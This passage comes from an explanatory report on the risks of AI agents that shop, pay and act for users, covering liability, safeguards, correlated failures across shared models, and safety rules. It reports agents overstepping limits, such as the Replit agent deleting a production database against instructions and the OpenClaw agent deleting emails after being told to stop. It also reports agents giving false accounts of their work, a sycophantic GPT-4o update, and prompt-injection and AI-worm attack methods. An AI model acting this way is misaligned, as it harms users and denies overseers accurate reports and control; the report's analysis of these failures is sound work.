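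Read-only access does not protect privacy. An attacker who hijacked the agent could learn the customer's balance, employer and regular payments, and use them in a convincing scam. Read-only access also rules out the tasks that some customers most want agents to do, such as paying bills, so those customers may keep handing over their passwords. Several bank executives told Axios that they would need to find a middle ground.

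### What happened when agents had too much access?

Some of the best-known failures in live systems destroyed data rather than losing money. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent could change the application's production database, the live copy that real users depend on. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

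The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent could experiment on a copy. It also worked on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

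Replit built its agent largely on Anthropic's Claude models, which were among the best at programming at the time, so the failure is poor evidence that weak models are dangerous. A better model might have obeyed Lemkin's instruction, but with the new separation in place, the same mistake would have damaged only a test copy.

*Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a similar incident from April 2026. A company founder reported that an agent in the coding program Cursor, running Claude Opus, had deleted his company's production database and all its backups with a single command to a cloud provider. Backups are much less useful if the agent can delete them too, which made this incident initially worse than Lemkin's. Lemkin could undo the damage because his agent had not destroyed the means of recovery.

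For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues deliberately looked for such failures in February 2026. They ran six agents for two weeks with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a model to a user's files, messages and other tools. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and their own virtual machines, on which they could run any command. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The researchers chose both models for their strong performance, so neither was weak for its time.

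Twenty AI researchers then talked to the agents and tried to break them. In one case, a researcher asked an agent they did not own, which ran on Kimi K2.5, to keep a fictional password secret. The agent revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and the researcher asked it to delete the email about it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After more pressure, it suggested resetting its whole email set-up, which it called a "nuclear" option. It asked for and received confirmation twice, then did the reset and lost access to its mail.

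The confirmations failed because the agent asked the wrong person. Its owner had not approved the reset. The agent also did not properly verify that the secret was gone, and the researchers found several cases in which agents reported success when the task had failed. The reset here was local, so the owner could presumably reconnect the account, but a user who trusted a false report of success might not realise that anything needed repair.

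Shapira and colleagues found at least ten significant security breaches. This shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. The researchers were trying to cause failures, gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw's default settings do, and let strangers message the agents, against OpenClaw's security advice. They acknowledge all of this and say they did not set out to measure failure rates.

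Some of the failures in the study were ordinary mistakes. One owner told an agent to check its email and reply when appropriate, and the agent kept replying to messages it had already answered. The researchers refined the instruction over several days and finally told the agent to reply only to unread emails. An agent with access to a real inbox could annoy a lot of people this way before its owner noticed, even if nobody attacked it.

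### Who pays for an unwanted purchase?

In the US, who is liable for an agent's payment depends mostly on whether the customer authorised it. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised charges. A charge counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act has similar protections for debit cards and bank transfers, but customers who are slow to report a problem can owe more.

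The debit rules have an exception that could matter a lot for agents. They do not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it. The customer bears the loss even if that person goes beyond their instructions, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. For example, if someone gives their nephew a debit card to buy milk and he also buys a video game, they generally can't get the bank to refund the game.

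An agent resembles the nephew, but it is not a person, and lawmakers did not write the rules with software in mind. A court might treat the agent's developer as the person to whom the customer gave access, or simply treat the agent as a tool the customer used. The customer would probably pay in both cases. The likely results for a credit or debit card look like this:

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss in the US |
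|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card number | The bank or the shop, if the customer reports it promptly |
| The shop sends a defective item | The shop, after a return or dispute |
| The agent chooses the wrong item and the user approves it | The user, unless the shop accepts a return |
| The agent buys something without asking | Probably the user, who gave it access |
| Planted text makes the agent buy something | Unclear |

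The last case is hard because the criminal has tricked the agent rather than the customer. US regulators treat a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal makes it using a password that they tricked the customer into revealing. But in this case the criminal never gets the password, and the payment comes from an agent that the customer chose to trust.

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reaches a similar conclusion about wrong orders. It quotes Aaron Painter, the head of the identity-verification company Nametag, who says banks consider customers responsible for a purchase if they authorised an AI to act. Painter has a commercial interest in the problem, but his description fits the law. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only credit-card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

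Visa plans to apply its normal rules to disputes over agents' purchases. When Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June 2026, Visa's Jack Forestell said a dispute would still depend on whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the shop processed it correctly (Fortune, 2026). According to Global News, he said the approach might change for cases where both were true but something else went wrong. The wrong headphones could be such a case, because the user meant to buy headphones and the shop sold exactly what the agent ordered.

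Consumer law can help even when card rules don't. In the European Union, people can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether they or an agent made the mistake. They may have to pay for return postage, and the right does not cover perishable food, custom-made goods or hotel bookings for specific dates. The US has no such general right for online shopping, so customers depend largely on each shop's returns policy.

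If users pay for most small mistakes, the companies that build agents have less reason to prevent them. The companies may also hear about fewer mistakes, because a user who gives up on a $20 return doesn't leave the bank record that a disputed charge would.

### Which losses do the safeguards stop?

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes several layers of protection. Each dot has its own computer, separate from the user's. Users choose which apps to connect and can set Custom Rules about what the dot may do. A separate check takes place before a dot acts. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI also requires users to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password.

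That last rule is probably the strongest protection against large losses. If it works as described, a dot that has signed in to a bank cannot empty the account by itself, however badly it misunderstands an instruction. The rule does not prevent smaller losses from shopping, and a customer who gives their bank login to an agent other than a dot may have no such protection.

Asking the user for confirmation can stop an unwanted purchase if the user notices the mistake. The o3 version of Operator asked in 94% of the cases where it should have. If users noticed half of the mistakes when asked, confirmations would stop 47% of all mistakes. Asking every time would raise that only to 50%, so in this example it would help much more if users paid closer attention.

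More warnings can make people less attentive. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) acknowledges that frequent false alarms can train people to click through without thinking. Anthropic's study of coding agents likewise found that people approved more actions automatically as they gained experience. ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check for every purchase, so users are always asked to approve it. A fingerprint proves that the right person approved the order, but that person may not have read it.

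**Spending caps** limit losses even when the user isn't watching. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that the partnership lets users cap spending, restrict which merchants the agent may use and set the amount above which it needs approval. A $200 monthly cap limits shopping losses to $200 a month. But it doesn't prevent a mistaken $20 order, and small mistakes like this could account for much of the total harm across millions of users. Kiplinger suggests giving the agent a separate bank account with a small balance, which needs no cooperation from the AI company.

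**Restricted credentials** mainly protect against theft. The payment companies can tie a token to one agent, so a criminal who steals it from a shop's records should find it hard to use elsewhere. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a similar product for businesses, which can give an agent a single-use virtual card. In Dots, a user can approve a login saved in the password manager 1Password, and OpenAI says the model never sees the password.

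These protections don't cover a password that the user pastes into the chat. OpenAI's *Customer Responsibilities in Safeguarding Financial Data* also tells users not to enter card numbers, security codes or PINs there. A restricted card can still be used for the wrong purchase. The agent in the headphones example could order the overpriced pair even if its token were impossible to steal.

Separate checks are useful if they can catch mistakes that the agent misses. If an agent makes a harmful error once in 1,000 actions and a second program catches 90% of those errors, the rate of uncaught errors falls to 1 in 10,000 actions. But the check adds very little if both programs misread a misleading page in the same way, so it works best when it doesn't depend on the same judgement as the agent.

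An attacker can plant text that tells an agent to open a web address containing private information, such as the user's email address. The attacker then reads the information in the website's logs, even if the page never loads properly. To prevent this, OpenAI checks the address against an independent index of pages that are already public. If the exact address is in the index, it is unlikely to contain one user's secrets, so the agent can open it. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

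This check doesn't involve judging whether a website is honest, so a clever message on the page can't change the result. But it covers only one kind of leak. An agent could still leak the same information by typing it into a form or sending it in an email. OpenAI also points out that a public page can still be misleading or contain harmful instructions.

Lambert argues more generally for putting controls outside the model. He mentions Summer Yue, an AI worker at Meta, whose OpenClaw agent began deleting large numbers of her emails and continued after she told it to stop. A model may not follow an instruction given in the conversation. If the surrounding program had blocked deletions without Yue's approval, the agent could not have continued, however it interpreted her message. Custom Rules will be more reliable for the same reason if OpenAI enforces them outside the model.

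**Refunds** can compensate for mistakes that the other safeguards miss, as long as somebody notices them. A refund covers the price of the wrong headphones, though not the time it takes to send them back, and it can't restore a deleted photo, recall an email or make up for a missed flight. Refunds also cost shops money in postage, staff time and goods they can't resell, so more mistakes by agents would make some shops less willing to accept agents' orders. Some retailers already ban agents (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

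An agent can also save money. The $300 refund on the TV would cover fifteen wrong $20 orders, so a user who got one such refund a year might reasonably accept a few mistakes. That trade-off makes sense for ordinary shopping, where the losses are small and the same person gets the savings, but less so for someone whose agent loses their rent money.

User review will probably become a smaller part of these safeguards. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchases over time. A user might let a dot spend up to $100 a week on groceries without asking. The cap and the payment token would still work, but the user would no longer review each order before payment. A seller who had learned how to steer the agent could then overcharge by a few dollars every week without exceeding the cap or giving the bank a reason to block the payment.

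## Do products built on the same model fail together?

A seller who learns to overcharge one shopping agent can probably do the same to others that run on the same model. Companies build many products on each foundation model, so a single fault can affect all of those products on the same day. This is called correlated failure: many agents or products fail at once from a shared cause. For a given error rate, correlation doesn't change the expected harm, but it can greatly increase how much is lost at once.

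### Why don't shared errors average out?

Suppose that N products run on AI models and that each has a probability p of failing on a given day. Write down a 1 for each product that fails and a 0 for each that works. The variance of each entry, which measures how far it tends to stray from its average, is p(1 − p). If the correlation between any two entries is r, each product also adds r × p(1 − p) for every one of the N − 1 others. Adding this up over all N products gives the variance of the number of failures:

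Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far the number of failures typically is from the average. If 10,000 products each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, the average is 10 failures a day regardless of how correlated the failures are, but the standard deviation depends heavily on that correlation.

| Correlation (r) | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | A pattern that would fit |
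|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 4 to 16 failures on about 19 days in 20 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 | About 110 failures on one day in 11, otherwise none |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | About 1,000 failures on one day in 100, otherwise none |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | All 10,000 fail on one day in 1,000, otherwise none |

If products fail independently, high failure counts in some are offset by low counts in others, so the total stays close to its average. Adding products makes the variation even smaller relative to the average. A million independent products that averaged 1,000 failures a day in total would have a standard deviation of 32, or 3% of the average. If a shared cause gave their failures a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation would be about three times the average with either 10,000 products or a million, so adding products would barely reduce the relative variation.

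A correlation of 0.01 between product failures matters across 10,000 products, because they form about 50 million pairs and each pair adds a little to the variance in the total number of failures. Even a correlation of 0.0001 would roughly double that variance compared with independent failures.

Companies can plan for 10 failures a day. But if 1,000 products fail together, customers can't get through to anyone, banks receive too many disputes at once, and many irreversible actions go through before anyone finds the cause. Shared faults are easier to notice, though, and a single repair can fix them everywhere. A fault in one obscure product might last for months because nobody sees a pattern.

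### What can make many agents fail at once?

A model update is the simplest shared cause of failure. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it. According to Trout and colleagues, OpenAI knew that the update would make the model more agreeable, but many people found it sycophantic because, for example, it reinforced users' delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

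GPT-4o was a strong model for its time, and this failure came from how OpenAI had trained it rather than from a lack of ability. It happened in a chatbot, but an agent with the same fault might praise a user's plan to put their savings into a dubious investment and then make the transfer. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the update had looked good in trials with a small number of users. So releasing an update in stages protects people only from faults that the company's measurements can detect.

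A provider outage usually stops products instead of making them do the wrong thing. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and the service that gives other companies access to OpenAI's models had errors for much of the day. Sometimes the outage starts at a cloud provider. Trout and colleagues estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents depend on. When one of Amazon's US cloud regions failed on 20 October 2025, it took down many online services, including the AI search engine Perplexity. An agent that stops is generally safer than one that keeps running and does the wrong thing, though it may leave a task half finished.

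Agents that run on different models can still share a flaw in a tool they all use. Salesforce sells Agentforce, which businesses use to build agents that work with their customer records. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security found that they could steal these records by planting instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, it followed the instructions and sent data to an outside address that Salesforce's software still trusted.

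Trout and colleagues describe the flaw as affecting all Agentforce agents, but Noma's attack could work only against businesses that used that web form. A more resistant model might have ignored the instructions, but the outdated list of trusted addresses was in Salesforce's software, not in the model. Security researchers, not criminals, have discovered most of the documented flaws of this kind.

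Many agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that 20 supported it. A serious flaw in the protocol could affect agents from competing companies at once.

An attacker can also deliberately make many agents fail. Researchers have demonstrated AI "worms", which are instructions in an email that make an AI assistant copy them into the messages it sends, spreading them to the recipients' assistants. Whether a worm spreads depends on how many others each infected agent infects. Suppose each one emails 50 other agents. If the worm works on 0.5% of them, each infected agent infects 0.25 others on average and the outbreak soon dies out. If it works on 8.5%, each infects more than four others on average, and the outbreak grows until somebody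 stops it or it runs out of targets.

Those two percentages are the lowest and highest success rates in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. People designed those attacks to fool one agent at a time, so the rates for a worm could be very different. Even so, resistance to manipulation matters more when agents message one another, because a moderately vulnerable model could allow an outbreak that a more resistant one would end almost immediately.

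A new model with no faults can also put many products at risk at once, even products that don't use it, if it is good enough at finding their flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Software that had been reasonably safe became easier to attack, at least for anyone with access to such a model.

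### Do three companies really serve over 80% of deployments?

Trout and colleagues write that over 80% of deployments depend on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In the firm's 2025 annual report on AI in business, Tully, Redfern and colleagues put the three companies' combined share at 88%, with 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google.

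In November 2025, Menlo surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies and asked what share of their AI work used each model. It then weighted the answers by the size of each company's use and checked them against published financial results. The 88% is therefore an estimate of the three providers' share of spending on access to models, not their share of deployments. A company that made a million cheap requests to a small open model and a few thousand expensive ones to Claude might count mainly as an Anthropic customer.

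The survey also provides little evidence about consumer agents such as Muse, and most of the products it covers are not agents. Menlo estimates that only 16% of large companies' deployments and 27% of startups' were systems in which a model plans, acts and adapts to the results.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 large companies by Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. It ranks OpenAI first, with about 56% of these companies' spending on models, twice the share that Menlo gave it. The difference may be partly because Andreessen Horowitz left out startups. But each firm ranked the company it had invested in first, so neither ranking deserves much trust. The same three companies lead the market in both surveys.

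Staufer and colleagues provide better evidence about agents because they counted products. Almost all of the 30 agents in their index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and the main exceptions came from Chinese developers. But the index gives an agent with a few thousand users the same weight as one with millions. Together, the sources support the claim that most Western agents depend on three companies, though nobody seems to have measured the exact share of deployments that do.

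Correlated failure depends more on the chance that two products have the same provider than on the top three providers' total share. On Menlo's figures, two randomly chosen dollars go to the same provider about 28% of the time. If products with the same provider have a correlation of 0.1 and all others have none, the average correlation is 0.028, and the standard deviation in the earlier example falls from 100 failures a day to 53. The swings with three large providers would therefore be roughly half as large as with one, but still about 17 times as large as with independent products.

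Staufer and colleagues point out that concentration also has a benefit, because safety testers can focus on a handful of models. Fixing a flaw they find in one of those models fixes it in thousands of products.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The estimate of 53 assumes that models from different companies fail independently, which may be too optimistic. Research on this question goes back to *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. They proved that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall result can get worse even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each used before.

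Suppose two firms use the same program to screen job candidates, and it wrongly ranks a poor candidate second. The firm that chooses first hires the top candidate, and the other hires the poor one. If the second firm had ranked the candidates itself, it would have had a separate chance to spot the mistake. The program can be better than either firm's own judgement and still leave them worse off overall, because they lose the benefit of a second opinion.

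Language models could cause the same problem even if each firm uses a different one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Also in 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities improve.

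These results come from test questions rather than from actions in people's accounts. The 60% figure only covers cases where both models failed, so it isn't the rate at which models fail on the same questions.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied decisions instead of test answers. They asked seven models to trade an asset in 64 invented situations that differed in the gap between the asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered five times per situation, and they averaged the answers. They then subtracted the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, since any sensible trader buys an underpriced asset, and measured how closely the remaining behaviour matched within each of the 21 pairs of models.

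The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more alike their remaining behaviour was. Their average score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning strongly predicted this similarity (p < 0.001), but whether they came from the same company did not significantly predict it (p = 0.28). Together, the two factors explained 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs. Because the models behaved alike, averaging the decisions of any number of them could not reduce the variance below about half that of a single model.

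Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. Their evidence is thin. The 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so they are not independent observations. The paper lists only two models from each company, so at most four pairs could have shared a provider, and so few pairs could easily miss a real effect of sharing one. Weak models may also match others less often only because their answers are more erratic.

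If the link with capability is real, weak models are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time, and are safer in that respect. But they probably make more mistakes overall. Suppose, again with 10,000 products and invented rates, that a strong model fails 0.1% of the time with a correlation of 0.1, while a weak one fails 1% of the time with a correlation of 0.01. The strong model averages 10 failures a day and the weak one averages 100, but the standard deviation is 100 for both. Switching to the strong model would therefore cut total harm by 90% without reducing the daily variation.

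### What if every agent reads the same false information?

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues put models into a simulated market with a single asset. Over 100 rounds, the asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the researchers measured how far the market price was from the true value. Each market included traders who bought and sold at random, and agents that all ran on the same model, which was Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

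The price followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of traders who were agents increased. When all the traders were agents, the average gap between price and true value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. The agents had fairly accurate information about the asset, so their similar behaviour helped correct the price.

The researchers then showed every agent eight false comments in each round. The comments said the agents' estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and told them to trade on a lower figure. With only agents in the market, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as with only random traders. When the comments were neutral, all of the agents' trades had pushed the price in the right direction. With the false comments, the share that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Sonnet did worst even though it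 was the most capable of the three by general test scores.

The experiment suggests that well-informed agents can stabilise a market and that misinformed ones can do more damage than random trading. It doesn't show that using the same model caused the damage, because all the agents read the same comments and no market included more than one model. A mixture of models might have done just as badly. The experiment also had no human traders for comparison, and people panic together too. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that real markets are much more complicated and that the results may differ in other areas.

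Outside finance, the equivalent might be a set of fake reviews that leads a million shopping agents to buy the same dangerous heater. Fake reviews fool human shoppers too, but people don't all read the same ones at the same time.

In the Flash Crash of May 2010, simple trading programs moved together and helped wipe nearly $1 trillion off the value of US shares. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour, but a million emails sent by mistake could not be taken back.

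In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove that when a group of agents all use one foundation model, the average loss in the worst cases cannot fall below a fixed level, however many agents join. This parallels the formula above, in which adding products doesn't reduce the effect of a shared cause. Both authors work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

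Separating agents into groups that can't communicate may stop a worm from spreading, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that it does not lower the floor, because every group still depends on the same model. They also argue that monitoring can't prevent irreversible harm, so regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. This assumes that nobody can review an irreversible action in time to stop it, which is reasonable for a monitor that reads logs afterward, but not for a user who has to approve a payment before it goes through. The paper's numbers are all illustrative, so they don't estimate how likely a shared failure is.

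### Does a backup model help?

Trout and colleagues give two reasons to expect fewer shared failures than the concentration of providers suggests. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, such as a small fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. They also write that most developers keep a second provider ready to take over, so a failure at one would not stop every product that uses it.

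A product that can use several model families is less exposed to a fault in one of them. OpenAI's Dots can use Astra, Terra or Sol models, so a bad update to one would not necessarily affect every task. This variety helps less if the provider's whole service goes down, or if the provider has trained all its models in the same flawed way.

It is harder to tell how common backups are. In Wang, Kahl and Xu's survey, 81% of companies were using or testing at least three model families. Less than a year earlier, the share had been 68%. But many choose different models for different jobs. A company that uses Claude for programming and GPT for customer support has no backup unless each can take over the other's work. In the agent index, only 9 of the 30 agents explicitly let users choose between providers, and HubSpot's Breeze supported only OpenAI's models. Muse and Dots run on their own companies'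 models, and neither Meta nor OpenAI seems likely to switch its users to a competitor's model.

A backup that works for one company may also fail if everyone needs it at once. If Anthropic's models stopped working and all its business customers moved to OpenAI and Google, those two would have to handle about 83% more business demand, based on Menlo's spending figures. They might not have enough spare computing power. Models also vary widely in how well they resist planted instructions, so some customers would end up on a less resistant one.

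Even a backup that works perfectly doesn't help with every shared cause.

| Shared cause | What a backup from another provider can do |
|---|---|
| Bad model update | Replace the faulty model, once somebody notices the fault |
| Provider outage | Keep the product running, if it has enough capacity and uses a different cloud |
| Flaw in a common tool | Very little, if both models use the tool |
| Attack that works on many agents | Stop some attacks, but others will fool both models |

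An outage is the easiest failure to handle, because the product can detect it and switch to a second model automatically. Wrong actions are harder to detect, because an agent that makes a mistake often appears to be working normally. To catch them, a company has to have the second model review each action before the agent takes it.

If two models each fail with probability p and their failures have a correlation of r, the chance that both fail is p² + r × p(1 − p). If each fails on 1 action in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only 1 action in a million. With a correlation of 0.1, both will fail on about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as often, and with a correlation of 0.5, on about 1 in 2,000.

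So a checker is still useful when models share errors. At a correlation of 0.1, it would prevent about 90% of the main model's mistakes, assuming it caught every one it could recognise. But a company that assumed the models' errors were independent would expect it to prevent 99.9%, and might give the agent far more access than it should. The product could also detect some double failures because the models disagreed. If Kim and colleagues' 60% applied to agents' actions, the models would make different mistakes in 40% of the cases where both were wrong, and the product could stop and ask the user. A spending cap can't share either model's mistakes, because it only compares two numbers.

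### How much protection does fast patching give?

AI companies can often fix a fault centrally within hours or days, and users don't have to install anything. Trout and colleagues call this an underappreciated benefit of a fast-moving technology. When developers rebuild much of the software every few months, hidden flaws have less time to accumulate, and attackers have less time to find them.

The harm from a shared fault depends heavily on how quickly the company fixes it. The illustrative agent with 10 million users takes 400,000 irreversible actions a day. If a bad update made 1 in 10 of them go wrong, there would be 40,000 irreversible mistakes a day. Reversing the update after six hours would limit the mistakes to 10,000. If the reversal took a week, as with GPT-4o, there would be 280,000, nearly twice as many as the agent would normally make in a year.

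However, a system that can send a repair to every user can also send them a fault. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. One estimate put the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion. No AI agent was involved, and the loss was still far below Anthropic's threshold for a catastrophe. But the incident shows that a shared update can do a lot of harm even when the company withdraws it quickly.

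Many weak models are open, so companies can download them and run their own copies. This makes shared failures from outages and updates less likely, because the copies keep working when a provider has an outage and no provider can change them overnight. But if researchers discover a flaw, each company has to replace its own copy. Some will take months or never do it, which gives attackers more time to exploit a known flaw. Menlo estimated that open models accounted for 11% of large companies' model use in 2025.

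The companies can also point to their record. According to Trout and colleagues, attacks that could spread widely across agents had only been demonstrated by July 2026, and none had persisted or caused a major loss. Failures from interactions among many agents had not caused catastrophic losses either. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, particularly since researchers had been publishing such attacks for more than two years.

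The absence of a major attack of this kind is weaker evidence about what will happen now. Even if such an attack had a 20% chance each year, the chance of seeing none in the year and a half between Operator's launch and July 2026 would have been 72%. For most of that time, few people had connected an agent to their email and bank cards, and Muse and Dots launched only afterwards.

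## Do safety rules and insurers look at a model's capability or at its reach?

Ordinary mistakes and shared faults can cost users millions of dollars in total, even if no single user loses much. Company policies, laws and insurance contracts determine whether anyone has to prevent, report or pay for these losses. The rules written for advanced AI depend mostly on capability, meaning what a model can do. Reach, meaning how many people a product affects, matters more under some older laws and to insurers.

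A hypothetical shopping agent runs on a weak model with 8 billion parameters. In one year it makes 100,000 mistakes, each of which costs a different user $200, for a total loss of $20 million.

### Would the companies' own policies cover the case?

These policies bind only the companies that write them, so suppose that Anthropic or OpenAI had made the model.

The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026. Unlike the 2023 version, it doesn't define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or dollars. Anthropic now uses the word in its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy calls for stronger precautions at four thresholds:

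- a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones;
- it works in a high-stakes setting where it could plausibly carry out sabotage;
- it can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

Anthropic calls these "capability or usage" thresholds, and the third depends partly on usage. It applies to AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and that have some ability to act independently and covertly. The sabotage must also make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely, so a consumer agent with access to millions of bank accounts may not qualify. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first for systems used inside major AI companies, where they could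 tamper with the training of their successors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, likewise argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through the company's own.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its policy requires a separate analysis if the company releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but not if an existing model goes from one million users to a hundred million.

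The policy has also become less strict about the harms it does cover. It relies less on fixed safety levels, such as the Level 2 that applied to Anthropic's first agent, and more on strong arguments that the risk is low. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the version introducing this approach had no gate that a model must pass before release, and that Anthropic would presumably judge its own arguments.

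Fraud and other ordinary harms still fall under Anthropic's separate rules for customers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new section on deceptive campaigns and clearer requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as finance. Those rules forbid customers from using an agent to run a scam, but they do little to help someone whose agent ordered the wrong heater.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still defines severe harm numerically, as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It no longer tracks persuasion, the one category in which it had rated Operator's risk as Medium.

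To be tracked, a capability has to create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The $20 million case is plausible and measurable, but the loss is thousands of times too small to count as severe, and refunds could remedy most of it. An outcome can count as "net new" if nobody could previously have achieved it at that scale or for that cost. A cheap agent that made an old kind of harm far more common might therefore meet that criterion, though the harm would still have to be severe.

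OpenAI applied the framework to its Astra model in September 2026. The company's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A single malicious user could do great damage with such a model, so it makes sense to test for the capability before release.

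Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names two signs that the risks were growing: the breach itself, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Neither involved a large number of users, so there is no obvious reason to expect the new version to give reach more weight.

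OpenAI does consider scale outside these thresholds. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats protection against "misuse and misalignment at scale" as the main task once a model is available to the public. But a company can have good safeguards for ordinary harms without promising to meet a particular standard.

### Do the EU and California count users?

The EU's AI Act considers both capability and reach. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' "reach", or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through products that other companies build on the model. The Act's preamble states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities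 and model reach".

However, high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where tokens are the short pieces of text the model trains on. The 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 7 × 10²³ operations by this estimate, or one-fourteenth of the EU's threshold.

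The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities *or impact* are equivalent. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision. Five describe the model itself: its parameters, training data, training computation, types of input and output, and measured capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The other two concern reach:

- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
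- the number of registered end-users.

So reach can help bring a model under the stricter rules, but it may not be enough on its own. The wording on designation allows impact as an alternative to capability, while the definition of systemic risk requires high-impact capabilities. The developer of a popular weak model would presumably rely on the definition to argue that the stricter rules don't apply.

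Under Annex XIII, the Commission considers how many users a model has, whether or not they have lost anything, so the $20 million would not be its reason for designating the model. But designation would require the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents, and some of that work might also reduce everyday mistakes.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses a much narrower test. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from "a single incident". The model must also have done one of three things:

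- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

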